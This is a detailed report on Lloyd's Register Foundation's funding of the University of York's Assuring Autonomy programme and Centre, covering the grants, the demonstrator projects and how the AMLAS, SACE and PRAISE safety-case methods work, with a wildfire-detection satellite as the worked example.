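# Lloyd's Register Foundation's funding of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York

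## The Foundation, the university and the two grants

Lloyd's Register Foundation is a British charity that funds research, education and standards in engineering safety. Since 2017 it has made two large grants to the University of York, in the north of England, to study how a company or regulator can know that a robot, a driverless vehicle or another machine that makes its own decisions is safe enough to use. The first grant, of £10 million, set up the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), which ran from 2018 to 2023. The university added £2 million. The second grant set up the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA, or the Centre), which opened in January 2024 and which the Foundation is funding until 2028. John McDermid, a York professor who specialises in software safety, has directed both. The second grant was probably worth about £4 million, although both partners call the Centre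 a "£10m partnership". The charity's accounts help show how these figures might fit together.

York and the Foundation use "assurance" to mean producing justified confidence that a system has some stated property. The property is nearly always safety, and the usual method is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For example, the makers of a robot that carries blood samples around a hospital would start from the claim that the robot is acceptably safe on those wards. They would then break that claim into smaller ones (it stops before it hits a patient, it never blocks a fire door) and support each with evidence a sceptic could check, such as braking tests or a log of trial runs. If the same robot moved to a school, they would have to argue the case again.

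The practice grew out of British nuclear regulation. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, caught fire and spread radioactive material over the surrounding area. Two years later Parliament brought in a licensing system under which companies had to satisfy government inspectors that their reactors were safe. Offshore oil and gas followed after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Under such a system the operator has to argue that its installation is safe, rather than only comply with detailed rules. This makes the approach attractive for new technology, for which nobody has yet written such rules.

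### A charity that owns a company

Lloyd's Register began in 1760 as a body that surveyed merchant ships and published its findings. (Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, is a separate organisation.) Lloyd's Register gave money to good causes for many years, and from 2004 did so through an educational trust, which received over £55 million from it in eight years. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Annual Review 2012 2013* (2013), changes in the law on public benefit then prompted a larger reorganisation. On 2 July 2012 Lloyd's Register became a company limited by shares, Lloyd's Register Group Limited, and the new Foundation took all of the shares. The Foundation is a charity, which the business helps to fund.

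The Foundation's income from its trading group varies widely. Lloyd's Register Foundation reported £44 million from the group in *It all adds up* (2017), its review of the year in which York won its first grant, and £60,000 a year later in *Curiosity, connected* (2018). According to its *Report and financial statements 30 June 2024* (2024), the figure was £20 million in the year to June 2024, although the group made a loss that year on turnover of £547 million. The charity's finances are steadied by a portfolio of investments, which was worth about £320 million in June 2024 and brought in a further £9.6 million that year.

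Under its 2019–2024 strategy the Foundation gave over £66 million in grants, and the number of awards per year rose from 36 to 73. In the first year of the next strategy it made 79 commitments worth over £15 million, according to the chief executive in the Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2025* (2025), though the table of awards in the same accounts lists 83. The newest figures, on the Foundation's *About us* page, are 96 grants and £18.6 million for 2025/26. Most of these awards are small, and dozens in the 2025 table are for £10,000 or less.

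York's grant was one of Lloyd's Register Foundation's larger ones. The Foundation wrote in 2018 that such grants could reach £10–15 million over five to ten years, because it preferred to concentrate its money on a few subjects. The £10 million for York was about 44 per cent of everything it awarded in 2016/17. A second £10 million grant that year went to the University of Manchester and Britain's Health and Safety Executive for work on the world's safety databases. The other nineteen awards totalled less than £3 million.

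### Why the Foundation chose autonomous machines

The Foundation chose the subject through what it calls a foresight review, an expert study of a technology that helps it decide where its money could make a difference. David Lane, a professor of robotics, launched the review of robotics and autonomous systems at the Foundation's conference in London in October 2016. The review drew on people who build or want to use such machines and on people with a social, legal or regulatory view of them. It covered how robots could make the world safer and what would have to happen first.

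When the university announced the programme a year later, it gave as the reason the review's finding that assurance and regulation, above all of safety, were one of the biggest obstacles to gaining the benefits of these machines (University of York, 2017). The university added that many industries understand safety engineering well, but some of the organisations advancing robotics did not know its established practices. On that view, the work included teaching those practices to newer firms and finding out where they no longer applied.

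The Foundation and the university both presented assurance as a way to get autonomous systems into use. Richard Clegg, then the Foundation's chief executive, called it key to their uptake, and McDermid spoke of realising the benefits "without unacceptable risk". Rolls-Royce, which was then developing autonomous ships, welcomed the announcement. The programme therefore started from the question of how to show that a system is safe enough, and left to others the question of whether anyone should build it, though this doesn't make the research any less careful.

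Lloyd's Register Foundation published its foresight review in October 2016. The charity's annual review and York's announcement both give that year, but its *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* page refers to the review "in 2018". That is probably the year the partnership started, which the same sentence goes on to describe. A 2018 date doesn't fit the order of events, because workshops on the review's priorities took place in March 2017 and the award to York followed by the end of that June.

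### The money

York and the Foundation announced the programme funded by the first grant on 9 November 2017. Its budget was £12 million, of which the Foundation had pledged £10 million and the university £2 million. Work was to begin in January 2018, with funding for an initial five years. The official launch, with guests from industry and other universities, was on 5 July 2018, the date of the University of York's *AAIP press release* (2018). The programme ran for six years. The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* page still gives the total as £12 million, so either the original money also covered the extra year or the later funding paid for some of it.

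Neither partner gives a plain figure for the second grant, and the best evidence is in the lists of awards at the back of the Foundation's accounts. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2023* (2023) lists an award of £2,794,000 to the University of York, the second largest to any institution that year, after the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. The 2024 accounts list another award to York, of £1,196,000, and the 2025 accounts list none. The two awards total £3.99 million, or about 6 per cent of what the Foundation gave away under its 2019–2024 strategy.

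Neither entry names the Centre, so linking them to it is an inference, though a fairly safe one. In its 2023 report the Foundation wrote that it had given the York programme follow-on funding during the year, and in 2024 it wrote of "a second grant" to establish the Centre. One grant could well produce two entries. The Foundation records the whole of a grant when it notifies the recipient, even if it will pay over several years, unless it has kept a right to end the grant early. A break point partway through would push some of the money into a later year, which would look the same in the accounts as two separate awards.

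The two grants in the accounts, £10 million and £3.99 million, add up to £13.99 million. This is close to the £13.9 million that Lloyd's Register Foundation gives on its page about the Centre as the value of its grant from 2017 to 2028. Someone may have cut the figure short instead of rounding it up, or York may have spent slightly less than its allowance, since the Foundation writes back unspent commitments every year (£1.9 million across all its grantees in 2023/24).

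| | First grant | Second grant |
|---|---|---|
| What it set up | Assuring Autonomy International Programme | Centre for Assuring Autonomy |
| Key dates | Announced 9 November 2017; ran 2018 to 2023 | Launched January 2024; announcement dated 3 April 2024; funding to 2028 |
| From the Foundation | £10m | About £3.99m (inferred from the 2023 and 2024 accounts) |
| From York | £2m | Not stated |
| Headline total | £12m | "£10m partnership" |

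The phrase "£10m partnership" appears on the Foundation's page and on the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* page, without a breakdown on either. The figure cannot cover all the funding since 2017, because the Foundation's share alone is larger. It may be left over from the original programme, which the Foundation called a "£10m investment" in *Helping develop the new autonomous world, safely*. Or it may be the budget of the Centre alone, in which case about £6 million has to come from York or other funders.

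The second reading seems more likely. York has consistently described the AAIP as a £12 million programme, including its own contribution, so the £10 million figure for the Centre on a university page presumably refers to different funding. If so, the Foundation's share of the cost has fallen from five-sixths for the first programme to about two-fifths for the second.

In its 2023 report, Lloyd's Register Foundation summarised a review of the programme's early impact that York had commissioned. The Foundation wrote that "the centre" had spent £41.6 million over six years on creating the Institute for Safe Autonomy, a research institute at the university. That is more than three times the AAIP's entire budget, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere, and the figure should not be counted as the Foundation's funding.

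### What each grant was for

Lloyd's Register Foundation explained in 2024 that the two grants had different purposes. The first was to build new knowledge and turn it into frameworks for assurance. The second was to apply those frameworks to real uses of the technology, together with the organisations concerned, and to advance skills and education. In 2023 the Foundation had described the second grant in much the same way, but also included building up capability in other countries.

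The first grant paid for research and for demonstrator projects, which tried out assurance methods on real applications. This work produced the methods that York now promotes, chiefly AMLAS for machine-learning components, SACE for whole autonomous systems and PRAISE for ethical questions. The second, smaller grant pays for getting people to use them. That may be the harder job, because a university can write guidance largely on its own authority but needs manufacturers, operators and regulators to adopt it.

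The Foundation also states in its accounting policies that its grants are subject to "qualitative review rather than strict performance criteria", so York does not appear to have had to meet numerical targets to keep receiving money. That is sensible for research, where nobody can promise a result, but less obviously right for a grant whose whole aim is uptake, which an outsider would want to see counted. The Foundation filed both of the later York awards under "Foundational", its heading for programmes that look beyond a five-year strategy, so it may not have expected quick results.

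### The funder's interest

The Foundation owns Lloyd's Register Group, which sells independent inspection and compliance services to the shipping industry. Autonomous ships are among the systems that York studies. If shipping regulators came to expect safety cases of the kind that York teaches, shipowners would need somebody to check them, and the Group sells that kind of service. Thomas Thune Andersen chairs both the Foundation and the Group, and Matthias Altendorf is chair-elect of both.

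The Foundation treats the connection as a strength. In 2017 it wrote that the group gave it a real-world view of industry's problems, helped it identify priority areas for investment and sped up the use of results. That is a reasonable argument, but the connection also gives a company with something to gain a say in what the charity studies.

The University of York states on its *The Centre for Assuring Autonomy* page that "Our work is independent", but doesn't explain there what protects that independence. A better safeguard may be that anyone who develops, regulates or researches autonomous systems, including Lloyd's Register's competitors, can use the Centre's guidance free of charge. DNV, a Norwegian company that also certifies ships, has formed a partnership with York on the safety of autonomous vessels. DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy*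 describes the Centre as "an independent research and innovation centre", although the Centre seems to have supplied that wording. The partnership is more persuasive evidence of independence, since DNV would have little reason to work with a research group that it thought was serving a rival.

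## What the first grant paid for, 2018 to 2023

Under the first grant, the AAIP spent part of its budget on research by its own staff and passed part on to other teams for demonstrator projects. It also funded fellowships. According to the University of York's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme* page, it trained people and wrote free guidance for developers and regulators. The demonstrators are the easiest part to follow because York published its funding terms and an account of what each project did.

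### The calls for projects

McDermid announced a call for demonstrators at the programme's official launch in July 2018. The University of York offered awards of £100,000 to £500,000 for up to ten projects. Companies, universities and groups of organisations anywhere in the world had about nine weeks to apply.

The University of York set six conditions for projects. Each project had to address a critical barrier to assurance or regulation, propose ways to assure or regulate the technology, and involve regulators. The work had to be new and possible to evaluate both during and after the project. Applicants had to build on an existing body of work and produce something fit for trials, and their results had to be useful to other industries. Requiring existing work probably made the money go further, because a few hundred thousand pounds could pay for safety research on a driverless car that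 a university already had, but not for a new car.

In July 2019 the University of York announced awards totalling more than £1.2 million to five projects, an average of about £240,000 each. The university's *£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence in robotics* (2019) describes the projects' partners and aims.

| Project | Partners | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Sense-Assess-Explain (SAX) | University of Oxford | Build vehicles that can explain their own decisions |
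| Automatic Testing Mechanism (ATM) | Australian National University | Work towards a safety rating for autonomous systems, like the NCAP ratings for new cars |
| CSI: Cobot | Universities of Sheffield and York | Show that factory robots can work safely beside people, without a cage |
| Safe-SCAD | University of Virginia, Carnegie Mellon University, University of York | Find out how a car can safely hand control back to its driver |
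| Assuring safety and social credibility | University of Hertfordshire | Test for a link between a robot's social behaviour and its safety |

*Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) summarises 22 demonstrators, and its summaries suggest that they produced very different kinds of results. The Safe-SCAD team built a neural network that predicted how a distracted driver would take back control, including the driver's reaction time. The Australian team looked for cases where paths that often lead to serious accidents resemble the paths people commonly take around a machine. In such cases, a slight error by the machine could cause a crash. The Hertfordshire project, a small feasibility study, found that people who analyse the hazards of assistive robots often overlook the robots' social effects.

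All the demonstrators together represent over £5.5 million of investment, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*. If the AAIP paid all of that, it spent a little under half of its budget on the demonstrators, at roughly £210,000 each. The figure may include money from the projects' partners, in which case the AAIP spent less. Some of the money also stayed at York, because the university was a partner in two of the five projects chosen in 2019.

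The University of York's *AAIP Demonstrators* page lists 26 projects. Eleven were in health and social care, four dealt with road vehicles and three with ships. Manufacturing and aviation had two each, and mining, space, agriculture and quarrying had one each. The Foundation owns a ship-inspection business, and the large share of health and social care projects is some reassurance that the programme was not run for that business's benefit.

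### Infusion pumps in intensive care

Patients in intensive care receive many of their drugs through a pump connected to a vein. Staff often make mistakes when preparing and giving these drugs, and a pump that adjusted the dose by itself might reduce those mistakes. Mark Sujan, a specialist in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment and each other), and colleagues including York's Ibrahim Habli investigated what it would take to show that such a pump was safe.

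The team wrote four scenarios with different levels of automation, according to the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*. They used these to explore how the people concerned saw the risks, the handover between clinician and machine, and the investigation that would follow if something went wrong. They then applied three methods of safety analysis to the pumps. The first, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, maps how the activities on a ward depend on one another and how they vary in practice. The second identifies the errors a person could make at each step of a task. The third was an approach from NHS Digital, then the health service's technology body. One paper from the work is titled "Muddling through in the intensive care unit".

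The broadest of the project's six recommendations is that developers and hospitals should look for hazards in the whole clinical system. For example, a pump could deliver exactly the dose its software calculated while nurses slowly lost the skill to notice a wrong one. Several of the other recommendations address similar risks. Sujan and colleagues wanted hospitals to maintain clinicians' core skills, teach them the limits of AI and consider creating specialist AI roles. They asked developers to design for handovers and consider how a machine would affect the relationship between patient and clinician. They also wanted regulators to promote existing good practice and bring the rules on healthcare AI into a single framework.

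According to York, the project influenced professional guidance and discussion. The team took its recommendations to organisations including the British standards body BSI and NHSX, a government unit for digital health. After a follow-on demonstrator, the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors published a white paper on human factors in healthcare AI. In its account of the project, York does not name any hospital or manufacturer that changed a pump or a procedure as a result.

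### A ship without a crew, from Hull to Plymouth

Three lawyers at Swansea University, Soyer, Tettenborn and Leloudas, ran a demonstrator that involved no machine. Their *Remote Controlled and Autonomous Shipping* describes an imaginary container ship, the MV Albion, sailing from Hull to Plymouth without leaving British waters. Operators in Swansea would control the ship, which would take over its own navigation if it lost contact with them. The lawyers worked through the voyage to find where English law would obstruct it. This seems to conflict with York's 2018 condition that projects produce something fit for trials, so York must have relaxed that condition or funded the work on other terms.

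Soyer and colleagues found no general rule of English port law that a ship must have a crew, but some local rules did require people on board. On the Humber, where the Albion would start, a powered vessel under way must have a competent person on the bridge and at least two people on board, and somebody must stay on board even when it is moored. In Plymouth, where the voyage would end, a ship must keep a radio watch from its wheelhouse. The Albion would therefore break the rules in both places. The researchers recommended lifting such rules for uncrewed ships that meet set safety standards. They also noted that nothing seemed to oblige a port to accept these ships, so a port could still insist on a crew.

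The international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping requires the officer in charge of the watch to be physically present on the bridge or close to it, and the lawyers doubted that a control centre in Swansea would count. Existing conventions and British regulations also set no technical standards for a control centre and no qualifications for its staff. The lawyers welcomed a competence standard that DNV had recently introduced for these operators, but still thought that regulators urgently needed to act. Other questions, such as who pays after a collision and how salvage would work, needed new legislation.

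The project's effects are harder to identify. The University of York credits the demonstrators as a group with having "influenced changes to regulation and policy". The Swansea report came out in January 2022, according to the university's *Remote control centres in autonomous shipping (Swansea University)* page. The government had already consulted on taking powers to regulate remotely operated and autonomous ships, from September to November 2021. The Department for Transport's *Maritime Autonomy and Remote Operations* traces those proposals to a 2019 report on gaps in the Merchant Shipping Act.

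The lawyers may still have had some influence before they published. In October 2021, while the consultation was open, they discussed a draft at a workshop with three people from the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the ship-safety regulator. A harbour master, several insurers and an employee of Lloyd's Register also attended. The project most likely added detail to a reform that the government had begun on other evidence.

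### How much of the workplace the projects studied

The infusion project's advice to study the whole system seems to have had limited effect on the other demonstrators. Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 of them and found that only one, ASSIST, had used a method for understanding the wider workplace. ASSIST adapted AI software from the company Corti, already piloted in Copenhagen, for the Welsh Ambulance Service. Its researchers observed and interviewed people, and sorted what they learned under six headings: people, tasks, tools, organisation, physical surroundings and external environment. They then used these findings to recommend how the service should use the software.

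Preston and colleagues thought that several other projects would have benefited from the same approach. One team, working on fruit-picking robots, wrote scenarios of the picking process and analysed them for safety, but it could have learned more by also studying how the robots would interact with the people and equipment already on the farm. The Safe-SCAD team called its work on drivers "human-centred", but Preston and colleagues disagreed because the team had focused on the interaction between one driver and one piece of software.

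The 2025 review's count of one in 22 is probably too low. York says the infusion project studied the clinical system "rather than the technology as such", and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method is designed for that purpose. The omission is odd, since Sujan and Habli worked on both the project and the review. The review also leaves out four of the 26 demonstrators on York's list, all of them in health care. The titles of two of these, "Human factors in AI" and "Human-Centred Explainability", suggest this kind of study. A fairer count might be three or four projects out of 26, which is still few for a programme about machines that work among people.

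### Training and the Body of Knowledge

In 2022 the AAIP gave bespoke courses to two regulatory organisations, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme publish 'A Year in Review'*. That December it brought together more than 40 staff from 11 regulatory and standards bodies for the first of a series of workshops on shared problems. Regulators of medical devices and vehicles, for example, may both have to judge a component that learned its behaviour from data. McDermid hoped that regulators would make faster progress by working together.

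The Body of Knowledge was the programme's free online guide. York organised it around the questions a developer has to answer: how a system must behave to be safe, how to build one that can be trusted to do so, how to control unsafe behaviour, and how to get approval to operate. The demonstrators supplied guidance and examples from their own fields.

The infusion pump, for instance, appears in the University of York's entry *1.2.1 Considering human-machine interaction* to show that clinicians have to supervise an autonomous system as well as use it. In the example, the pump is giving insulin according to one of several dosing scales, and its software estimates a 70 per cent chance that the patient needs a different one. The pump switches scales but also displays an "uncertainty marker" so that a clinician knows to check. The Swansea lawyers, Soyer, Tettenborn and Leloudas, turned their work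 into another entry, *4.1.2 Understanding the requirements of rules and regulations*.

York now keeps the Body of Knowledge in an archive of the AAIP's work. Guidance like this dates quickly if nobody revises it, especially where it describes the law.

### The totals and the question of outside evaluation

The University of York gives these totals for the programme's six years:

- 26 demonstrator projects
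- 169 peer-reviewed papers
- contributions to 14 research, regulatory and standards publications
- over 1,000 people trained

The papers average 28 a year and all passed peer review, so they are solid evidence of research, but they don't show that engineers used it. The training figure is harder to interpret because York does not break it down by length or level, so somebody who came for an afternoon may count the same as somebody who took a full course. The 14 publications could matter most, since a standard or regulation affects companies whose engineers never read a journal. But York's figure includes research publications too, and "contributed to" could mean anything from drafting a chapter to sending in comments. York also says that the programme contributed to government white papers and that its projects appear as case studies on the government's website, so officials at least knew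 of the work.

Finding out whether the programme made any machine safer or changed any regulator's decision would require asking developers and regulators what they would have done without it. York had insisted that its demonstrators be open to evaluation, but the record is less clear for the programme as a whole. McDermid wrote in the 2022 review that independent consultants had been evaluating its impact, while the university describes its *AAIP Impact Report 2022* as the result of a research project that "we undertook". Both descriptions probably refer to the review of early impact that York commissioned and the Foundation later summarised. If so, the outside consultants were working for the programme they were assessing.

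The programme or its successor produced the other reports that the University of York cites as evidence on its *Assuring autonomy for the benefit of all* page: the demonstrator review, the final programme review and the annual reports. The Foundation hired the consultancy Technopolis to evaluate its flagship programmes, and its 2024 accounts report evaluations of other work, but neither it nor York appears to have published an evaluation of the AAIP by anyone independent of the university. The 2022 exercise came too early to cover the programme's final year or what developers and regulators have since done with its results.

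## How the York safety-case methods work

AMLAS (for machine-learning components), SACE (for whole systems) and PRAISE (for ethical questions) each guide a developer from a description of a system to a written argument about it, with argument patterns to fill in. The patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing arguments that dates from York in the 1990s, according to *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022). The main claim sits at the top of the diagram and the evidence at the bottom.

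The AAIP's most detailed worked example is a satellite that looks for wildfires. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) presents the safety argument for its neural network, developed by a team from York and Craft Prospect, a satellite company in Glasgow. The design has eight small satellites, each with an onboard network that examines every image for fire and sends a short text alert to the ground. The fire service would then decide how to respond. A satellite could send about 30 full images during an eight-minute pass over the ground station, whereas 30 alerts would take about a tenth of a second.

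### From two hazards to a target for the network

AMLAS stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the assurance of a machine-learning component into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. The developer starts with the safety requirements for the whole system and descriptions of the system, its environment and the component. Each stage produces evidence and one part of the safety argument. If a test fails, the developer may have to return to an earlier stage, even to the requirements.

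In scoping, the developer identifies which system requirements the component must help to meet. The wildfire team began with the hazards that the emergency services might miss a fire or respond to one that does not exist. A false alarm can be dangerous because it takes crews away from real fires, and operators who receive too many may start to ignore alarms. The team wrote four requirements for the alert service and assigned three to the network.

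The developer then turns those requirements into something that can be measured on a model. This takes judgement, because some errors are much more dangerous than others. The AMLAS guidance gives the example of a car misreading a 40 mph sign, where reading it as 70 is much worse than reading it as 30. The wildfire team translated its requirements as follows.

| The alert service must | The network must | Why |
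|---|---|---|
| Locate a fire to within 200 m | Mark no point more than 6 pixels outside the real fire | Six pixels represent 180 m on the ground |
| Tell the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | (No requirement) | Timing depends mainly on the satellites' orbits and communications |
| Detect 95% of the fires it photographs | Detect 95% of fires above a standard intensity threshold | The existing service misses 5% |
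| Raise no more false alarms than the existing service | Raise no more than 52 a month | That is the existing service's average |

The existing service is NASA's FIRMS. The University of York's *2.2.1.2 Defining understanding requirements* explains that FIRMS is the standard for false alarms, so a network that does at least as well counts as safe.

The team also required the network to be robust, which means meeting its targets in all the conditions it is meant to handle. These included farmland, forest, grassland, industrial areas and cities, in every season and under any amount of cloud. The team excluded deserts, the sea, night-time, faint fires and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres.

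### What counted as evidence

For data management, the developer specifies the data that the model needs and checks the actual data against that specification. AMLAS requires data that is relevant to the place of use, covers the expected conditions, has accurate labels and is suitably balanced. As an example of poor balance, the guidance cites a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6 per cent of the training data came from men. The developer must also hide the verification data from the people who build the model, since they could otherwise tune it to pass.

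The wildfire team trained its network mainly on satellite images of South America from 2018. A set of rules had labelled the fires automatically, and nobody had corrected the labels by hand. The team noted that the rules could mistake intense heat in a city for a fire.

During model learning, the developer builds and tests candidate models and logs the reasons for each choice. The team's first network missed significant areas of fire, so they cut the images into smaller tiles and adapted the network to fit. The new version missed fires in 8 of 1,000 test tiles and raised no false alarms. The team reported this as detecting 99.2 per cent of fires, which is correct only if every tile contained a fire, and they do not say whether every tile did.

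Verification was a harder test, using images that people from a different organisation chose from places such as New Zealand, North Dakota and Tokyo, including some difficult cases. The network failed on every urban image, with many false detections. It failed on only one of the others, where it put the fire in the wrong place for reasons the team could not explain. The urban failures may well come from the training labels, which sometimes counted city heat as fire. The team concluded that the safety case should record cities as a limitation on use.

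For deployment, AMLAS requires tests of the component inside the system and a system design that can detect and tolerate the component's errors. The University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)* describes how the team tested the network. The satellites had not flown, so the team used representative hardware in a simulated mission, with real images of Oregon. They had planned to compare the network's detections with those of FIRMS, but the two sets of images came from different times of day, so they judged the results by eye against three standards of increasing strictness. The first gave no errors, the second gave 4 missed fires and 27 false alarms, and the third gave 7 missed fires and 96 false alarms, from 921 detections.

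The network missed far fewer than 5 per cent of fires on any of these counts. Hawkins and colleagues wrote that it "marginally missed" the limit of 52 false alarms on the strictest count and met it on the other two. That description is too generous, because 96 false alarms is nearly double the limit. The limit is also for a month, whereas the tests covered a set of simulated satellite passes, and it is the FIRMS average for the whole United States, which the team applied to Oregon alone.

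A fairer comparison is the share of detections that are wrong. FIRMS detects about 5,000 fires a month in the United States, so about 1 per cent of its detections are false. The network matches that share only on the most generous count. Its share was about 3 per cent on the middle count and about 10 per cent on the strictest. The evidence that the network finds fires outside cities is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it avoids false alarms.

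### The rest of the system

AMLAS assumes that the right safety requirements for the whole system are already set. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) is York's method for setting them. York first issued it in July 2022, and the current version is *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). The developer starts with a concept for the machine and a definition of "sufficiently safe", and must argue that the machine meets that definition both inside and outside its operating context.

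SACE has eight stages. The published wildfire case does not extend beyond the neural network, so the right-hand column below is only an illustration of how SACE might apply to the satellites.

| Stage | What the developer does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context assurance | Defines what the machine does by itself, and where and when | Detects fires over Oregon in daylight |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios identification | Looks for decisions that could lead to harm | A fire is burning and the satellite sends no alert |
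| 3. Safe operating concept assurance | Sets out how the whole machine must behave to be safe | The four requirements on the alert service |
| 4. Safety requirements assurance | Divides those requirements among the machine's parts | The network gets the accuracy targets |
| 5. Design assurance | Justifies the design at each level of detail | Why eight satellites are enough |
| 6. Hazardous failures management | Finds and controls failures that the design could introduce | The only ground station breaks down |
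| 7. Out of context operation assurance | Shows that the machine stays safe outside its context | A satellite passes over a city |
| 8. Verification assurance | Gathers evidence that the machine meets its requirements | Trial alerts match known fires |

Much of this is ordinary safety engineering. *The Safety of Autonomy* includes the search for single points of failure among the established principles that still apply to autonomous systems, and the wildfire design has an obvious one in its single ground station. The second stage's analysis of decisions is more specific to autonomy. The developer lists what is really happening, the machine's estimate of what is happening and the actions it could take, then looks for combinations that cause harm.

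For the satellite, one such combination is a real fire that the network misses. Another is a fire that the network recognises but that other software wrongly treats as a duplicate of an earlier alert and does not report. Testing the network alone would not reveal the second problem.

The AMLAS case connects to the SACE case at the point where the developer assigns requirements to components. If a component uses machine learning, the developer can use AMLAS to argue that it meets its requirement, and this argument then supports the one for the whole machine. Richard Hawkins, an author of both methods, said in the University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* (2022) that the machine-learning case "fits into the system safety case".

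A problem with the component can also change the system's safety case. Once the wildfire network had failed on cities, a developer using SACE would have to exclude them from the operating context and decide what the satellites should do when they fly over one. Switching off the alerts would prevent false alarms but leave real city fires unreported. It might be better to have a person check those detections. The SACE guidance warns that handing over to people has its own risks, because a driver who takes over from an autonomous car may need around 35 seconds to steer steadily.

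SACE might also have exposed a gap in the wildfire requirements. The service is meant to report a fire within three hours of its start, but the network does not work at night or on very small fires, so the service could not meet that target for a fire that began just after dark. The University of York's requirement covers a "visible active fire", which may be meant to deal with this, but people living near the fire would still have no warning.

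SACE does not specify how safe a system must be. Hawkins and colleagues describe a UK Law Commission consultation on driverless cars that offered the public three possible standards, including "safer than the average human driver". None won majority support. SACE also covers only the work done before a system enters service, so the operator needs other methods to keep it safe afterwards.

### An argument about ethics

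PRAISE, short for principles-based ethics assurance, applies the same kind of argument to whether it is ethically acceptable to use a system. The developer starts with a particular system, the setting in which it will operate and the people it will affect. The main claim is that none of those people could reasonably object to its use. Porter and colleagues support this claim with four principles that they adapted from medical ethics:

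- **Beneficence:** the system should benefit the people it affects.
- **Non-maleficence:** it should not cause them unjustified harm.
- **Respect for human autonomy:** it should leave them able to act on their own reasons.
- **Justice:** the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy should be fairly distributed.

Transparency supports all four, because people need to be able to examine both the system and the argument for it.

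Porter and colleagues use an imaginary robotaxi service as their example. If their method were applied to the wildfire satellites, again as an illustration, the benefit would be earlier warnings and the main harm would be wasted or missed responses. The fire service would keep its autonomy because it decides whether to act on an alert. Justice would be harder to show, because city residents would get a less reliable service than people in the countryside. The satellites could also supply commercial customers with information on fire damage to property, and a householder might reasonably object if an insurer used this information to dispute a claim.

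Porter and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is higher than much proposed regulation requires. It is also less precise than a limit of six pixels, because people can disagree about which objections are reasonable. Porter and colleagues want the people affected to help fill in and check the argument. That should reveal more objections, but somebody still has to choose who takes part and decide when an objection has been answered.

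### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is little firm evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Such evidence would be hard to obtain, because serious accidents are rare and an industry that adopts safety cases often changes its regulation and management at the same time. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports criticisms that the approach offers too little guidance on building a good argument, depends on the culture of regulation and handles uncertainty poorly. Critics also point to confirmation bias, because a team whose job is to argue that its system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is.

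The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's makers had completed its safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so the work became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and clearer, not abolished.

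The York authors respond to such criticism mostly through the design of their methods. AMLAS and SACE give developers the detailed guidance that critics found lacking, and developers are supposed to build the safety argument alongside the system, while they can still change the design. Under AMLAS, the people who gather verification data should test the model "to breaking point", and the argument patterns mark places where the developer has to justify confidence in the evidence. Hawkins and colleagues also argue that an explicit safety case is easier for others to review and criticise. Porter and colleagues warn against working through PRAISE "mechanically".

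This answers the complaint about guidance well and the complaint about bias only partly. The wildfire team reported the city failures and published enough detail for a reader to see that the false-alarm result was weaker than they suggested. But they described 96 against a limit of 52 as a marginal miss, the sort of generous reading that critics expect from people assessing their own work. A regulator would need a sceptical outsider to check the numbers. The methods also produce a lot of documents. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians, lists 34 pieces of evidence for one component, so a team in a hurry could easily treat AMLAS as paperwork too.

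### Who has used the methods, and who paid for them

Developers had downloaded the AMLAS guidance over 1,000 times by 2023, but downloads are weak evidence of use. Better evidence is the emergency-braking safety case, which appeared in April 2022. That was five months before the wildfire team submitted its own paper, so the team's claim to have produced the first fully developed safety case for a machine-learning component is open to doubt. The company Craft Prospect is also documented as a user, but it worked with York on an AAIP demonstrator and had not launched the system. Reviewers from Bosch, NHS Digital and the defence laboratory DSTL commented on a draft of AMLAS, which shows interest from industry and government more than adoption.

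*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) draws heavily on SACE for SACRED, a method meant for railway systems still at the concept stage. These are all research uses, and none of them shows a regulator accepting an AMLAS or SACE case as grounds for letting a system operate. PRAISE is further from practice, since its demonstration used an imaginary service.

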